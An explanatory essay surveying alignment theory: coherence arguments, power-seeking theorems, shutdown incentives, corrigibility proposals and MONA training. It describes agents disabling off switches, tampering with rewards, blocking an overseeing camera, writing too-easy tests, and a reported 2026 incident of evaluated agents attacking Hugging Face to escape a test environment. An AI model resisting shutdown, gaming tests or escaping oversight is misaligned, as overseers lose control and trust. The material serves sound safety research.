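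The pump also assumes that the agent accepts every swap it likes, but a ranking of options doesn't by itself determine which trades an agent will make. *a confusion about preference orderings* describes an agent that prefers A to B and C to both, but can only get from A to C through B. If it can plan even a little, it will move from A to B despite preferring A. Similarly, a pizza eater who sees all three swaps coming could refuse the first and keep the penny without changing any preference.

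### Shah's twitching robot

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, raised a more basic objection in 2018. He argued that Yudkowsky's claim that advanced systems will look like expected-utility maximisers predicts nothing, even if true, because every possible system already fits that description.

Take any policy π, and let π(h) be the action it takes after history h. Define

U(h, a) = 1 if a = π(h), and 0 otherwise,

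and add up these scores over the agent's life. The policy π scores 1 at every step. Over a fixed number of steps, any agent that acts differently scores less, so π maximises U. If an agent could live longer by departing from π, the function has to give it 0 for every step after its first departure. Dewey had used a similar construction in 2011 to show that his own framework covered reward maximisers.

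Shah describes a robot whose motors are connected to a random number generator, so it only twitches. Suppose it twitches left, right and right. A utility function that gives one point for each twitch that matches this sequence scores the robot 3 and the other seven possible sequences 2 or less, so the robot maximises this function. If the robot then falls apart, some utility function gives a point for falling apart at that exact moment. No one can exploit the robot, because it has no preferences that a trade could work against.

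A machine built to twitch as many times as possible, by contrast, would have a reason to guard its power supply and stockpile spare parts, and Shah agreed that a superintelligent version would be a threat. The danger comes from what Shah called goal-directed behaviour, a category he deliberately left to intuition, and not from maximising a utility function alone, since both machines do that. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, by Ronny Fernandez, condenses the objection to the premises that all behaviour maximises some utility function and that not all behaviour is goal-directed. Fernandez considered the argument technically sound but thought it missed an important connection between coherence and goals.

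Shah also argued that in a world without chance, most of von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions don't apply, leaving little more than the requirement that preferences not be circular. It would be strange if that requirement alone implied that a machine would seize power, and even stranger if the danger depended on whether the universe contains chance. He also questioned the common warning that a slightly wrong utility function leads to disaster. If the function assigns 1 to acceptable histories and 0 to the rest, mistakenly assigning 1 to a history in which a person stubs a toe would lead to nothing worse than a stubbed toe. The warning is convincing only for functions that encode a broad goal partly incorrectly.

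Shah thought people probably would build goal-directed systems, so he was not arguing that AI is safe. But his reasons were economic and technical, and they need defending separately. One critic replied that Yudkowsky had never claimed that coherence arguments alone show that AI will be goal-directed. On this reading, Yudkowsky took goal-directed agents as given and used coherence arguments to show that expected utility is the right mathematics for describing them. Shah accepted that claim, but thought readers had come away with the stronger one.

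### Ngo on states and trajectories

Shah's construction needs a utility function over histories, so an obvious remedy is to allow only utility functions over states of the world. Richard Ngo examined this in *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019). He first noted that von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions concern an agent's preferences at one moment, among mutually exclusive outcomes. Yudkowsky's claim is about what an agent does over time, so applying the conditions to it requires deciding what counts as an outcome.

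Shah is right that no behaviour is incoherent if outcomes are whole trajectories of the universe. A traveller might pay $50 to go from San Francisco to San Jose, $50 to go on to Berkeley and $50 to return to San Francisco. The traveller may like round trips, in which case spending $150 to end up at the start is not a money pump. Katja Grace makes a similar joke in AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, where an airline announces that it has money-pumped a passenger who flew out and came home.

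If outcomes are states at a single instant, a coherent agent gives each state a fixed value and chooses by the Bellman equation, with that value as the reward and no discounting. Under this definition the traveller does look incoherent, provided that staying put was an option. Ngo objected that no theorem requires an agent to keep the same utility function over time, although he accepted that a very capable agent would probably protect the one it had. He also objected that the definition excludes ordinary goals, such as writing a book that at least one person reads in every year of the next thousand. A snapshot of the world can't establish whether this has happened, since the records may be missing or forged. Shah's example was a musician who wants to play a whole song and would not be satisfied to play the last note while falsely believing that the rest came before it.

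The third problem Ngo raises is that nobody returns to exactly the same state. The traveller comes back older and with new memories. Someone who refuses an ice cream and accepts the same offer a second later has chosen between different pairs of states, because the second time they remember having refused. People ignore such details, but the mathematics doesn't require an AI to ignore them.

Adding a record of the past to the state lets Markov rewards express more goals, and it also lets a utility function over states rationalise behaviour that would otherwise count as incoherent. If the record is complete, such a function can rationalise any behaviour. The notion of coherence therefore depends on someone choosing a coarser description of the world. Ngo concluded that it would be more honest to talk about goal-directedness, which is openly subjective. He later added a note saying he was no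 longer confident in his two definitions but stood by the broad argument.

### What would give coherence some content

Defenders of the coherence argument have answered by adding assumptions about the goals that real systems will have.

One such assumption is that the goals are simple. Shah's utility function has to list an action for every history, and there are too many histories for any machine to store such a list for an arbitrary policy. Real machines must work from something more compact, and a compact utility function is more likely to describe a recognisable goal. Shah agreed that, for this reason, an agent with an explicit utility function inside it would usually be goal-directed. But compactness alone isn't enough, because a random number generator connected to motors is also compact. The argument also needs the premise that the compact thing inside the machine describes what the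 machine is trying to achieve.

Training and competition might supply that premise. Almost any training environment that scores later results will penalise strategies that run in circles, much as evolution penalised animals that wasted energy. Such training would remove a preference for circular trades, even though a utility function over histories could represent it. One defender of Yudkowsky's argument cited the July 2026 attack on the AI company Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents carried out during a cyber evaluation. The defender argued that agents with arbitrary preferences over histories would have been too incoherent to get out of their test environment. A critic answered that this is a good argument, but one about training. It explains why outcomes would matter to the agent, and the conclusions about resources and survival follow from that. Without this explanation, the argument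 still lacks the step that Shah said was missing. The Hugging Face attack is evidence that trained agents can pursue an outcome over many steps, but an agent can do that without ranking every gamble consistently.

Grace takes a position between the two sides. An agent with some goals and some inconsistencies will do better by its own standards if it removes the inconsistencies, so it faces pressure towards coherence even though no theorem guarantees that it will become coherent. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* adds that this pressure acts only on agents with preferences that their own choices might frustrate. Shah's robot has no such preferences, so it faces no such pressure. Grace's argument therefore applies only to agents that start out at least partly goal-directed.

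John Wentworth and David Lorell gave the most exact reply in *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem*. They considered a deterministic Markov decision process in which the agent knows the current state and only the final state earns a reward.

Suppose a robot can move between an east and a west depot at every step, and its policy is always to stay where it is. If this policy is optimal, the east must be worth at least as much as the west, because a robot that starts in the east could end in the west but stays. The west must likewise be worth at least as much as the east, because a robot that starts there also stays. The two are therefore worth the same, and the policy is not optimal under any utility function that favours one depot.

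For longer problems, let V_t(s) be the highest final value that the agent can still reach from state s at time t. An optimal policy always moves to a next state with the highest V. If the policy chooses A over B from one state and B over A from another, when both are available each time, then A and B must have the same V, and the final states they lead to must have the same value. If a series of such reversals connects all the final states, the policy is optimal only if every final state has the same value, which would make every other policy optimal too. Wentworth and Lorell proved that policies of this kind are exactly those that no non-trivial values can justify.

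The theorem applies to the twitching robot if someone writes down its random twitches in advance, as a table of moves for each place and time. Such a table will usually send it east from some places and west from others for no reason, and with enough of these reversals it can't be optimising where it ends up. Yet the robot still maximises Shah's function over histories. Wentworth and Lorell say that the restriction to final states is essential, because any policy would be optimal for some non-trivial values if earlier rewards could be chosen freely. *Coherence of Caches and Agents*, a related essay by Wentworth, similarly restricts its claims to long-term utility. On their view, a coherent system maximises utility over some specified thing, and the interesting cases are those where that thing is far in the future. An incoherent system can still be a utility maximiser if short-term rewards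 dominate its choices. The theorem is therefore more informative about agents that discount little than about those that discount heavily.

The proof involves no trader or adversary, so it also answers the objection that nobody will money-pump a superintelligence. The result extends to nearly optimal policies, for which reversals imply that the values are nearly equal. It does not extend easily to agents that are unsure what state they are in, which Wentworth and Lorell call the more interesting and realistic case. The test is also easy to pass. A robot in a building with 100 rooms might avoid ending up in one particular room whenever it can, and otherwise wander at random. Its policy is optimal if that room is worth 0 and every other room is worth 1. This one consistent aversion is enough to make the robot coherent in this sense, but it would have little reason to gather resources. Theorems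 about how many utility functions do give an agent reason to gather resources need different assumptions.

### Thornley on gaps in preferences

In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), the philosopher Elliott Thornley denied that coherence arguments work. Many writers had claimed that certain theorems show an agent must be representable as an expected-utility maximiser or else risk pursuing dominated strategies. Thornley argued that the theorems they cited do not show this. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem and Savage's do not mention dominated strategies. Dutch book arguments do show that an agent can suffer a sure loss, but they constrain its probabilities and not its preferences. The complete class theorem shows that avoiding dominated policies amounts to maximising expected utility, but it assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive, which is much of what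 the argument was supposed to prove.

Thornley thought completeness was the condition agents could most easily do without. An agent's preferences can be incomplete even though it has to do something when offered two options, because there are two ways to lack a strict preference. Someone offered one of two pots, each containing ten dollar bills, will be indifferent, and adding a dollar to either pot will make them prefer it. Someone choosing between a Fabergé egg and their long-lost wedding album may also have no preference, but adding a dollar to the egg might not give them one. Thornley calls this second attitude a preferential gap, and completeness rules it out.

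The standard attempt to exploit such an agent uses three options. A is the egg, B is the album, and A− is the egg minus a dollar. The agent prefers A to A−, but has a preferential gap between B and each of the other two.

| | Options | What the agent might do |
|---|---|---|
| First choice | keep A, or go on to the second choice | go on, since it does not prefer A to B |
| Second choice | B, or A− | take A−, since it does not prefer B to A− |

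An agent that passes up A and then takes A− has lost a dollar for nothing, even if it knew about both choices in advance. But its preferences did not require this choice. Thornley proposed a rule that prevents the loss, under which the agent never chooses an option it likes less than one it has already turned down. After passing up A, the agent may take B but not A−.

The rule would be of little use if it sometimes forced the agent to choose against its preferences. Suppose it did. The agent has turned down A and now faces B and C. The rule forbids B because B is worse than A, which leaves C, and C is worse than B. Strict preference is transitive, so C is also worse than A, and both remaining options are worse than the one the agent turned down. The proof assumes that the agent knows what choices are coming and can reason backwards from them, so it would have kept A and the situation never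 arises.

Wentworth had earlier suggested a rule that works less well for such agents, which was to accept a trade only if it brings a strict improvement. This rule keeps the agent from losing the egg in the example. But if the album (B) leads to the egg plus a dollar (A+), the agent will never get the extra dollar, because it never trades the egg for the album.

The philosopher Johan Gustafsson, whose 2022 book uses money pumps to defend each of von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions, objected in the comments on Thornley's essay. He argued that A is no longer available at the second choice, so the agent has no reason to let it affect the choice between B and A−. Thornley replied that this argument is about what rationality requires, while the argument about AI depends on a prediction that advanced systems will ignore the options they have passed up. He saw no reason to expect that of systems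 that have good memories and would benefit from using them.

Shah answered that theorems always have conditions, and that people leave some out when describing them in English. He agreed that an agent with complete and transitive preferences must maximise expected utility or risk dominated choices, and saw Thornley's point about completeness as a version of his own point that an agent may have no preferences at all. Thornley agreed with most of this but thought the omission mattered, because completeness is the assumption a designer might reject. He also noted that the usual money pump shows only that strict preferences must not be cyclic. Showing full transitivity, which also covers indifference, seems to require assuming completeness first.

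Another commenter asked whether an agent that follows the rule ends up with complete preferences. Once it has turned down the egg, it treats the album as better than the egg minus a dollar. Thornley granted that the gaps would close after the agent had turned down a wide enough range of options, but said that this might take a very long time or never happen. Until then, an observer could detect the gaps. Suppose an agent picks the egg over the album, then trades the egg for the album, and then refuses to trade the album for the egg plus a dollar. An observer who knows that the agent's basic tastes are stable and that it likes money can infer a gap from these choices.

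Another practical reason to expect gaps in an agent's preferences is that comparing every pair of options takes effort, and closing the gaps arbitrarily may create circular preferences, which are exploitable. Wentworth and Lorell would reply that coherence is about revealed preferences, so an agent's choices can be tested whatever its attitudes. That is true, but an agent that follows Thornley's rule chooses partly based on what it has turned down. Applying Wentworth and Lorell's theorem to that agent requires including this history in the state, which raises Ngo's problem again.

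Thornley did not conclude that future systems would fail to maximise expected utility, since ordinary training might produce expected utility maximisers for other reasons. He also did not claim that agents with incomplete preferences are safe.

### Preferences measured in language models

Whether trained systems have coherent preferences is also something researchers can measure. Mantas Mazeika and colleagues did this in *Utility Engineering* (2025). They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes and repeatedly asked language models which of two they would prefer, in both orders. They then fitted a utility to each outcome, treating it as a random quantity with mean μ and variance σ². The probability that a model picks x over y is

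P(x over y) = Φ((μ_x − μ_y) / √(σ_x² + σ_y²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the means differ by 1 and both variances are 1, the model should pick x about 76% of the time.

The 500 outcomes form 124,750 pairs, and the fit has only 1,000 adjustable numbers, so it could easily have failed. The fit improved as models became more capable. Among the largest models, the chance that preferences among three outcomes formed a cycle was below 1%, compared with 25% for answers picked at random. More capable models also valued gambles closer to their expected utility. On open-ended questions, the largest models chose the outcome with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. GPT-4o's choices about delayed outcomes fitted hyperbolic discounting, which can lead an agent to reverse its plans, better than discounting at a constant rate.

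These results avoid Shah's objection because the researchers fixed the list of outcomes before they fitted the utilities. They do not settle Thornley's objection, because a forced choice between two options leaves no way to report a preferential gap, and the fitting procedure treats a split vote as near-indifference. Detecting a gap would take something like the test with the extra dollar. The method also mostly records models' answers to short questions, which may differ from what the same models do during a long task.

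In *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025), Ariba Khan, Stephen Casper and Dylan Hadfield-Menell questioned how stable such answers are. They tested whether surveys can measure the cultural values of leading language models, and found that the models' expressed preferences varied considerably with question format. A model's position on one set of issues also poorly predicted its position on others. They studied cultural alignment rather than expected utility, so their findings do not refute the low rate of circular preferences, but they do suggest that a fitted utility function may partly reflect the questionnaire rather than the model. Counting each question format as a different outcome could preserve the model's coherence, but the function would then give no prediction for a new format.

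### Preferences as a target for alignment

Expected utility theory does not rule out terrible preferences, even in a perfectly coherent system. This is one of Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' main objections to preference-based alignment. In their view, that approach assumes that preferences adequately represent human values, that rationality means satisfying one's preferences as far as possible, and that AI systems should be aligned with the preferences of one or more people.

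They reject the first partly because values have content that a ranking leaves out. A person may choose one action because it is kind and another because it is fair. An observer can't tell from the choices alone which reason the person acted on, or what they would do where kindness and fairness conflict. Such values may also be incommensurable, meaning that no common scale measures both. If so, someone who can't rank two options has made no mistake, and an AI that fits a single utility function to their choices will attribute to them a fixed trade-off between the values that they never had. This inability to rank the options is the human counterpart of Thornley's preferential gap.

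Zhi-Xuan and colleagues dispute the second assumption, drawing on arguments that rational agents need not obey expected utility theory. They would also replace the third with the view that an AI system should follow normative standards suited to its social role, such as that of a general-purpose assistant, and that the people it affects should negotiate those standards. Similarly, professional codes do not define a doctor's duties to a patient as simply whatever the patient prefers. The proposal leaves open how to settle disputes among those people and how to turn the agreed standards into a training signal. A developer using reinforcement learning will still need some kind of score.

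## How the choice of objective changes power-seeking and shutdown results

Omohundro's chess robot resisted shutdown because its utility function counted every game it would ever win. An agent with a different objective might not resist. Researchers have since proved results about power-seeking and shutdown for several kinds of objective, and the results depend on what the objective evaluates and how much weight it gives to the distant future.

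### Counting the reward functions that favour staying on

Suppose a robot can either let its operators switch it off permanently or stay on and settle in one of three rooms. This gives four possible end states. Each gets a random reward, drawn independently from the same distribution, with no bonus for staying on. The robot tries to maximize only the reward of the state it ends in. Each end state is equally likely to have the highest reward, and three of the four are rooms, so staying on is best under three in four of these reward functions.

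*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) proves a theorem based on this kind of count. Omohundro and Bostrom had expected highly intelligent agents to seek power, while sceptics such as Yann LeCun thought the worry came from treating machines as if they were human. The theorem addresses this dispute for an agent that follows an optimal policy in a Markov decision process with finitely many states, where reward depends only on the agent's current state.

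The theorem also holds without random rewards. For example, a reward function might give 5 for being off and 1, 2 and 3 for the rooms. These numbers can be shuffled among the four states in 24 ways. The 5 lands on "off" in 6 of them and on a room in the other 18, so the share in which a room is best is again 3 in 4. More generally, suppose the end states available after one action include a relabelled copy of those available after another. (The off state, for instance, can swap labels with any of the rooms.) Then at least half of the shuffled versions of any reward function make the action with more end states at least as good as the other. This result applies to agents that maximise average reward, which is the limit as γ approaches 1.

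Turner and colleagues also give a measure of power. If V*(s) is the highest return available from state s, and R(s) is the reward for being there now, then

POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s) − R(s)],

where the average runs over reward functions. Subtracting R(s) removes a reward that the agent can no longer influence, and the factor in front turns the total into an amount per step. With rewards spread evenly between 0 and 1, a state that the agent can never leave has a power of 1/2, the average of one draw. If the agent can stay where it is or move to a second state and remain there, its power is 2/3, the average of the larger of two draws. If the second state sends it straight back, its power is only 0.59 at γ = 0.9, because it can collect the better reward only every other step.

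A lower discount factor weakens the tendency to stay on. Suppose the robot has to spend one step in a hall before it reaches a room. Let O be the reward for being off, H the reward for the hall, and M the highest of the three room rewards. Per step, switching off is worth O, and staying on is worth (1 − γ)H + γM. If rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the chance that O is below any given number in that range is the number itself. H averages 1/2 and M averages 3/4, so the share of reward functions that favour staying on is

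(1 − γ)/2 + 3γ/4 = 1/2 + γ/4.

This is 72.5% at γ = 0.9, 62.5% at γ = 0.5 and 50% at γ = 0, where the robot compares the hall with being off and ignores the rooms behind it.

The count also holds without perfect optimisation. A robot that picks at random among the end states it considers good enough will still end up in a room three times out of four, because random rewards make all four states equally likely to be chosen. Chess programs show a similar effect. In 1994 Don Beal and Martin Smith gave a program random scores for board positions and found that it still played better the further ahead it searched. A deep search over random scores favours moves that keep many later moves available, which happens to be useful in chess.

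However, the theorem does not establish how a robot will behave under any particular reward function. A designer who writes 5 for "off" gets a robot that switches off, even though most shuffled versions of the same numbers would keep it on. Designers don't shuffle their reward functions, so applying the theorem to real systems requires a separate reason to think that those systems' goals resemble a random draw. In *What power seeking theorems do not show*, the philosopher David Thorstad argues that such theorems give little support to the claim that AI may soon pose an existential risk. In the example, seeking power means keeping three rooms available, and concluding that an AI would take power away from people requires further argument.

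### Scores for states, observations and actions

The share also changes if the random numbers are assigned to something other than states. Suppose the robot takes one more action after choosing "on" or "off", and three actions are formally available either way, because a program can keep sending commands to motors that have no power. If utility is assigned to sequences of actions, three sequences begin with "off" and three with "on". The best of the six is equally likely to be in either group, so only half of these utility functions favour staying on.

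The gap between the objectives widens with more steps. Suppose the robot has ten more steps and, if it is on, chooses one of three rooms at each step.

| What gets a random score | Possibilities after "off" | Possibilities after "on" | Share favouring "on" |
|---|---|---|---|
| The final state | 1 | 3 | 75% |
| The whole sequence of observations | 1 | 59,049 | 99.998% |
| The whole sequence of actions | 59,049 | 59,049 | 50% |

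Alexander Turner, the theorem's lead author, later made the same comparison. He concluded that the tendency to seek power is extremely strong for arbitrary utility functions over observations, moderate for rewards on states, and absent for utility functions over both actions and observations, where optimal behaviour looks like random twitching. Shah's twitching robot maximises a function of this last kind. Turner also suggested that a random utility function over observations might make AIXI far more dangerous than a random reward function would make an ideal reinforcement learner. When a history's score is a sum of state rewards, histories that share states have related scores, so far fewer histories after "on" have an independent chance of outscoring the one after "off".

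By this count, replacing Markov rewards with a general utility function can make the problem worse if the function scores what the agent sees, or make it vanish if the function scores what the agent does. But the count in the second row assumes 59,049 unrelated numbers, and nobody would write down a goal like that. Goals with short descriptions are a tiny and unrepresentative sample of such functions. The count also depends on how the modeller divides up the world. A model that distinguishes being off in each of the three rooms has three "off" end states, which lowers the first row to 50% unless the model also adds detail to the "on" states.

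### Power without rewards or discounting

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, shows that the argument doesn't depend on the reinforcement learning framework. His agent moves through a finite decision tree, and its utility depends only on the final outcome, with no discounting. The agent has more power at a point in the tree when the set of lotteries over outcomes it can still bring about is larger. To represent ignorance about the agent's goals, he considers random utility functions that favour no outcome in advance, rule out no pattern of utilities, and almost never assign the same utility to every outcome.

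If one branch of the tree offers every lottery that another does, and some more, an agent with a random utility function is more likely than not to choose it. The result is stronger when the larger set of lotteries extends beyond the smaller one in every direction. Suppose there are three outcomes, and the agent can give each one any probability between 0.2 and 0.6 on the first branch, or between 0.1 and 0.8 on the second, as long as the three add up to 1. The second branch lets the agent get an outcome it wants with probability 0.8 instead of 0.6, or cut the probability of one it wants to avoid to 0.1 instead of 0.2. This branch is better for any agent that isn't indifferent among all three outcomes, so an agent with a random utility function almost certainly chooses it.

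The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow has objected that some definitions of power make it true by definition, and therefore uninteresting, that power is useful. In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), he found that agents with random desires would be biased towards leaving less to chance, preserving their desires and keeping choices open, but not towards the other means on Bostrom's list, such as gathering resources. Tarsney grants that his own first results are elementary but points out that they imply agents will give something up to gain power. In the example, the agent that wants one outcome can expect a utility of 0.6 on the first branch and 0.8 on the second. If trying for the second branch carries a risk p of ending with 0, the attempt is worthwhile when (1 − p) × 0.8 > 0.6, or when p is below 25%.

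Most real choices open some options and close others, and the argument gives no general answer for them. Tarsney proved that no complete ranking of positions by power can predict which one an agent with an unknown goal is more likely to choose. Suppose there are ten outcomes. A veto lets the agent exclude one and leaves the other nine equally likely. A boost raises one outcome's probability to 3/12 and leaves the others at 1/12 each.

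| The agent's utilities | With the veto | With the boost |
|---|---|---|
| One outcome is worth 0, the rest 1 | 1 | 0.92 |
| One outcome is worth 1, the rest 0 | 0.11 | 0.25 |

An agent prefers the veto if it is easy to please and the boost if it is hard to please. Without knowing which kind of agent is more common, we can't say which position is more attractive. Absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty, is an exception because every expected-utility maximiser ranks it at least as high as anything else. Near-absolute power is almost as attractive. Tarsney therefore thinks the argument is more predictive for an AI that could realistically achieve near-total control than for one in a world of many competing powers, where seeking power is risky and means giving up other things worth having.

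He also leaves open whether gaining power means taking it from others. If a group of very accommodating friends orders a pizza, each has absolute power over the toppings, since the rest would go along with any suggestion. Power becomes scarce when agents want different things and won't defer to each other. An agent might also intrinsically dislike seeking power. If agents can have such preferences, no goal would attract all of them. But Tarsney argues that if we know nothing about an agent's preferences, it is as likely to be attracted to power as averse to it, so power-seeking might still be the more common choice.

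Dropping the discount factor barely changes the power-seeking argument, since the final outcome carries full weight however long it takes to reach. The argument's weak point is its assumption that we know nothing about a system's goals and can treat them as a random sample. Developers choose the training data and the rewards, so the resulting goals may not resemble a random sample, even if developers can't determine them exactly.

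### When disabling the switch is worth the trouble

Suppose an agent can earn 1 now, after which its operators switch it off. Alternatively, it can spend five steps disabling the switch, earning nothing, and then earn 1 at every later step for ever. The second plan is worth

γ⁵ + γ⁶ + γ⁷ + … = γ⁵/(1 − γ).

| γ | Comply | Disable the switch |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.06 |
| 0.7 | 1 | 0.56 |
| 0.8 | 1 | 1.64 |
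| 0.9 | 1 | 5.90 |
| 0.99 | 1 | 95.1 |

Disabling the switch gives the agent more reward than complying only if γ is above about 0.755. The reward function is the same in every row, so a designer could make the agent comply by changing the discount factor alone. For an undiscounted agent with a fixed lifetime, the designer could do this by changing the lifetime. If the agent expects six steps in total, disabling the switch gives it a reward of 1, which is no more than it gets by complying. If it expects seven, disabling the switch gives it more.

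This protection depends on how long it takes to disable the switch. If it takes 50 steps, the critical discount factor rises to 0.944. At γ = 0.99, complying is better only if disabling the switch takes more than 458 steps. If the agent can keep earning 1 per step while disabling the switch, any γ above 0 makes disabling it worthwhile. Discounting therefore adds the most safety when disabling the switch is slow and forfeits a lot of reward, and little when it takes a single command.

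A short horizon also makes an agent less capable. The delivery robot with γ = 0.7 left the van where it was and delivered one parcel instead of ten. In *MONA* (2025), Sebastian Farquhar, Vikrant Varma and colleagues tried to avoid this loss by relying on an overseer's foresight instead of the agent's. Training rewards each step for its immediate result and for the overseer's approval, which depends on how useful the step looks for the rest of the task. It gives a step no credit for rewards that arrive later. The agent is in effect trained with γ = 0, but it can still learn to fetch the van, because an overseer who sees that the van will help with later deliveries can approve of that step. Disabling the switch brings no immediate reward and no approval, so training doesn't reinforce it, even if it would bring a large reward later.

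In one experiment with MONA, an agent in a small grid earned rewards for pushing boxes into a hole, and a camera was meant to stop it after the first box. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent learned to block the camera's view and push in more boxes, while with MONA it pushed in only one, as intended. In another experiment, a language model wrote tests for a program, then wrote the program, and was rewarded when the program passed those tests. Ordinary training led it to write tests that were too easy. Training with MONA avoided this and produced programs that were better by an independent measure, although the model earned less of the flawed reward.

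An agent trained with MONA can't learn a strategy whose value the overseer doesn't recognise in advance. Ordinary reinforcement learning might find a surprising but legitimate plan by trial and error, but MONA would never reinforce the plan's early steps. The method also doesn't prevent cheating that takes only one step. And the overseer has to judge each step by foresight, because if approval depends on how similar plans turned out, long-run results get back into the reward and restore the incentive to interfere.

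Another proposal keeps the long horizon but changes what the agent believes about its rewards. In *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026), Ebtekar and Cohen describe a variant of AIXI whose true rewards lie between 0 and 1, but which considers it possible that some action will lead to a reward of −L. Suppose L is 99 and the agent expects 0.8 per step if it carries on as usual. A new scheme that could earn 1 per step is unattractive if the agent sees more than a 0.2% chance that it leads to −99 per step instead. The agent comes to trust familiar situations, where it has only seen good rewards, and avoids novel ones. If its expected reward falls to −1 or below, a trusted mentor takes over.

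Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the agent eventually does about as well as its best mentor at almost all steps, and that its reward-seeking part is never the first to cause certain simple kinds of event. If "someone has disabled the switch" is a simple enough condition and no mentor ever brings it about, the agent won't either. The guarantee depends on how well the mentors act, and it applies to an ideal agent that no computer can run exactly.

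### Objectives that allow correction

A designer can try to write an objective that gives the agent no reason for sabotage, instead of making sabotage unprofitable. Soares, Fallenstein, Yudkowsky and Armstrong tried this in *Corrigibility* (2015), which set out the shutdown problem. Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) restates their five requirements. Three make up the shutdown problem: the agent should obey its shutdown button, should not block it, and should not try to get it pressed. The other two are that any successors the agent builds should respect the button, and that the agent should otherwise pursue its normal goal.

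*Corrigibility* (2015) gives the agent one utility function for when the shutdown button has not been pressed and another for when it has. If the agent expects 10 from its normal task and 1 from shutting down, it gains 9 by keeping people from pressing the button. If shutting down is worth 13 instead, it gains 3 by pressing the button itself. The proposed solution adds a correction to the shutdown utility, 9 in the first example, that makes the two expected values equal whatever the agent does beforehand, so it gains nothing by influencing whether the button is pressed.

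An agent that is indifferent to its shutdown button has no reason to keep the button working. If a successor without a working button would take even slightly fewer resources to build, the agent builds that one. The paper showed that the correction meets only some of the requirements, and left the problem open.

Steven Byrnes, then an independent alignment researcher, argued in *Consequentialism & Corrigibility* (2021) that part of the difficulty comes from assuming that an agent's preferences are entirely about future states of the world. An agent with only such preferences values people's control over it only as far as that control helps bring about the states it prefers. People also have preferences about how things happen, and Byrnes suggested building an AI that wants both to complete its task and to keep people in control throughout. He accepted that some preferences about the future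 are necessary, because an AI without any would be bad at inventing things. His proposal still needs a way to give a machine the concept of "people staying in control", and to stop its desire for results from weakening its desire for people to stay in control.

Omohundro's chess robot had a preference over trajectories and still resisted shutdown, so such a preference is not enough by itself to prevent resistance. Byrnes's suggestion works only if the agent prefers trajectories in which it accepts correction.

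Nayebi offers a proof that ordinary discounted reward can't meet all five requirements. The agent sees only part of a finite world and maximises an expected discounted return, with γ strictly between 0 and 1. The proof makes three further assumptions:

- The agent can switch itself off, after which it earns 0 for ever.
- It can tamper with its reward, which permanently replaces later rewards with a constant more than twice the highest genuine one.
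- Some states that people consider catastrophic have positive rewards.

Each assumption leads to a failure. If continuing to run is worth more than 0, the agent doesn't switch itself off. Tampering gives the agent the constant reward r̄ at every step, for a discounted total of r̄/(1 − γ), which is more than it can earn without tampering. If a valuable resource lies beyond a catastrophic state, the best policy is to pass through that state to reach the resource. Letting the reward depend on the whole history doesn't help, because the argument uses only the rewards that come after each choice.

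The third assumption already includes a mistake in the reward function, so the proof shows only that an agent will exploit a bad reward, not that every reward is bad. The second assumes an agent that values a plan by the rewards it will later receive through the reward channel. Everitt and colleagues proposed agents that instead judge the future by their present reward function, so they don't have this reason to tamper. If tampering takes effect only at the next step and yields no reward in the meantime, the factor of two guarantees that it beats waiting only when the discount factor γ is at least 1/2.

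Nayebi then proposes five scores, for deferring to people, keeping the off switch usable, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects and doing the task. He weights them so that safety takes priority over the task. In a one-step game in which the agent can act, wait for permission or switch itself off, he proves that every optimal policy waits, tells the truth and keeps the off switch usable. The weighted scores still add up to a single number, so the important change is that this number now depends directly on what the agent does, with +1 for waiting and −1 for acting without permission.

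The guarantee is harder to get over many steps, because a violation now might bring higher scores later. If α is the weight on deference, waiting instead of acting gains about 2α immediately but could change later deference scores by as much as 2αγ/(1 − γ). Both amounts grow in proportion to α, so raising it helps only when the discount factor γ is below 1/2. For more patient agents, the proof needs limits on the size of the rewards. An agent that asks permission for everything is also only as beneficial as the person who answers. In one of Nayebi's examples, a fully corrigible agent does harm at every opportunity because its overseer always says yes.

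### Catastrophe from objectives about outcomes

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) distinguishes consequentialist objectives, which score outcomes, from objectives that score the agent's actions directly, such as imitating what a person would do. An outcome in the model can be a complete trajectory of observations, so the paper's result covers discounted returns based on observations as well as utilities over final states.

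In the paper's model, a designer's true reward function r* assigns each outcome a value between −1 and 1. The designer conveys r* imperfectly, and a very capable agent that knows its environment maximises the resulting proxy. The paper compares two baselines that use no information about r*. A robot with random settings falls over and does no harm, while a superintelligent robot that maximises a random reward function rearranges the world in ways that nobody wants. The paper calls performance catastrophic if it falls below a threshold V, set between the performance levels of these two baselines.

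To stay above the threshold, the proxy must contain at least

(1/p) × [V log₂(V/q) + (1 − V) log₂((1 − V)/(1 − q))]

bits of information about the true reward function. Here p is the highest probability, averaged over possible environments, with which a capable agent could bring about any one chosen outcome. The number q is roughly how well the agent does when it maximises a proxy that contains no information, with an allowance for variation. The part in brackets reflects how hard it is to identify a safe outcome. Dividing by p is necessary because most outcomes turn out to be unattainable, so the designer has to identify many safe alternatives.

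For a coding agent, Marklund and colleagues estimate that specifying one outcome might take terabytes, and that the designer might need millions or billions of them. The formula can also give small numbers. With V = 0.5, q = 0.01 and p equal to one in a million, the bracket comes to 2.33 bits and the total to 2.3 million bits, or about 290 kilobytes, which is smaller than many photographs. Reducing q to one in a million raises the bracket only to about 9 bits. The total becomes prohibitive only if safe outcomes are extraordinarily rare. How rare they are is an empirical question, and the theorem takes the answer as an input.

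The theorem also assumes that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent, so learning that a blackout in one city is bad would reveal nothing about a blackout in another. A second theorem relaxes this assumption by sorting outcomes into groups. The agent can generalise perfectly within a group but not at all between groups. Marklund and colleagues argue that the information requirement would stay large if similar outcomes tend to be attainable or unattainable together. Human values have much more structure than either theorem allows, and an agent that learns this structure might need far less information. Marklund and colleagues leave other kinds of generalisation to future work.

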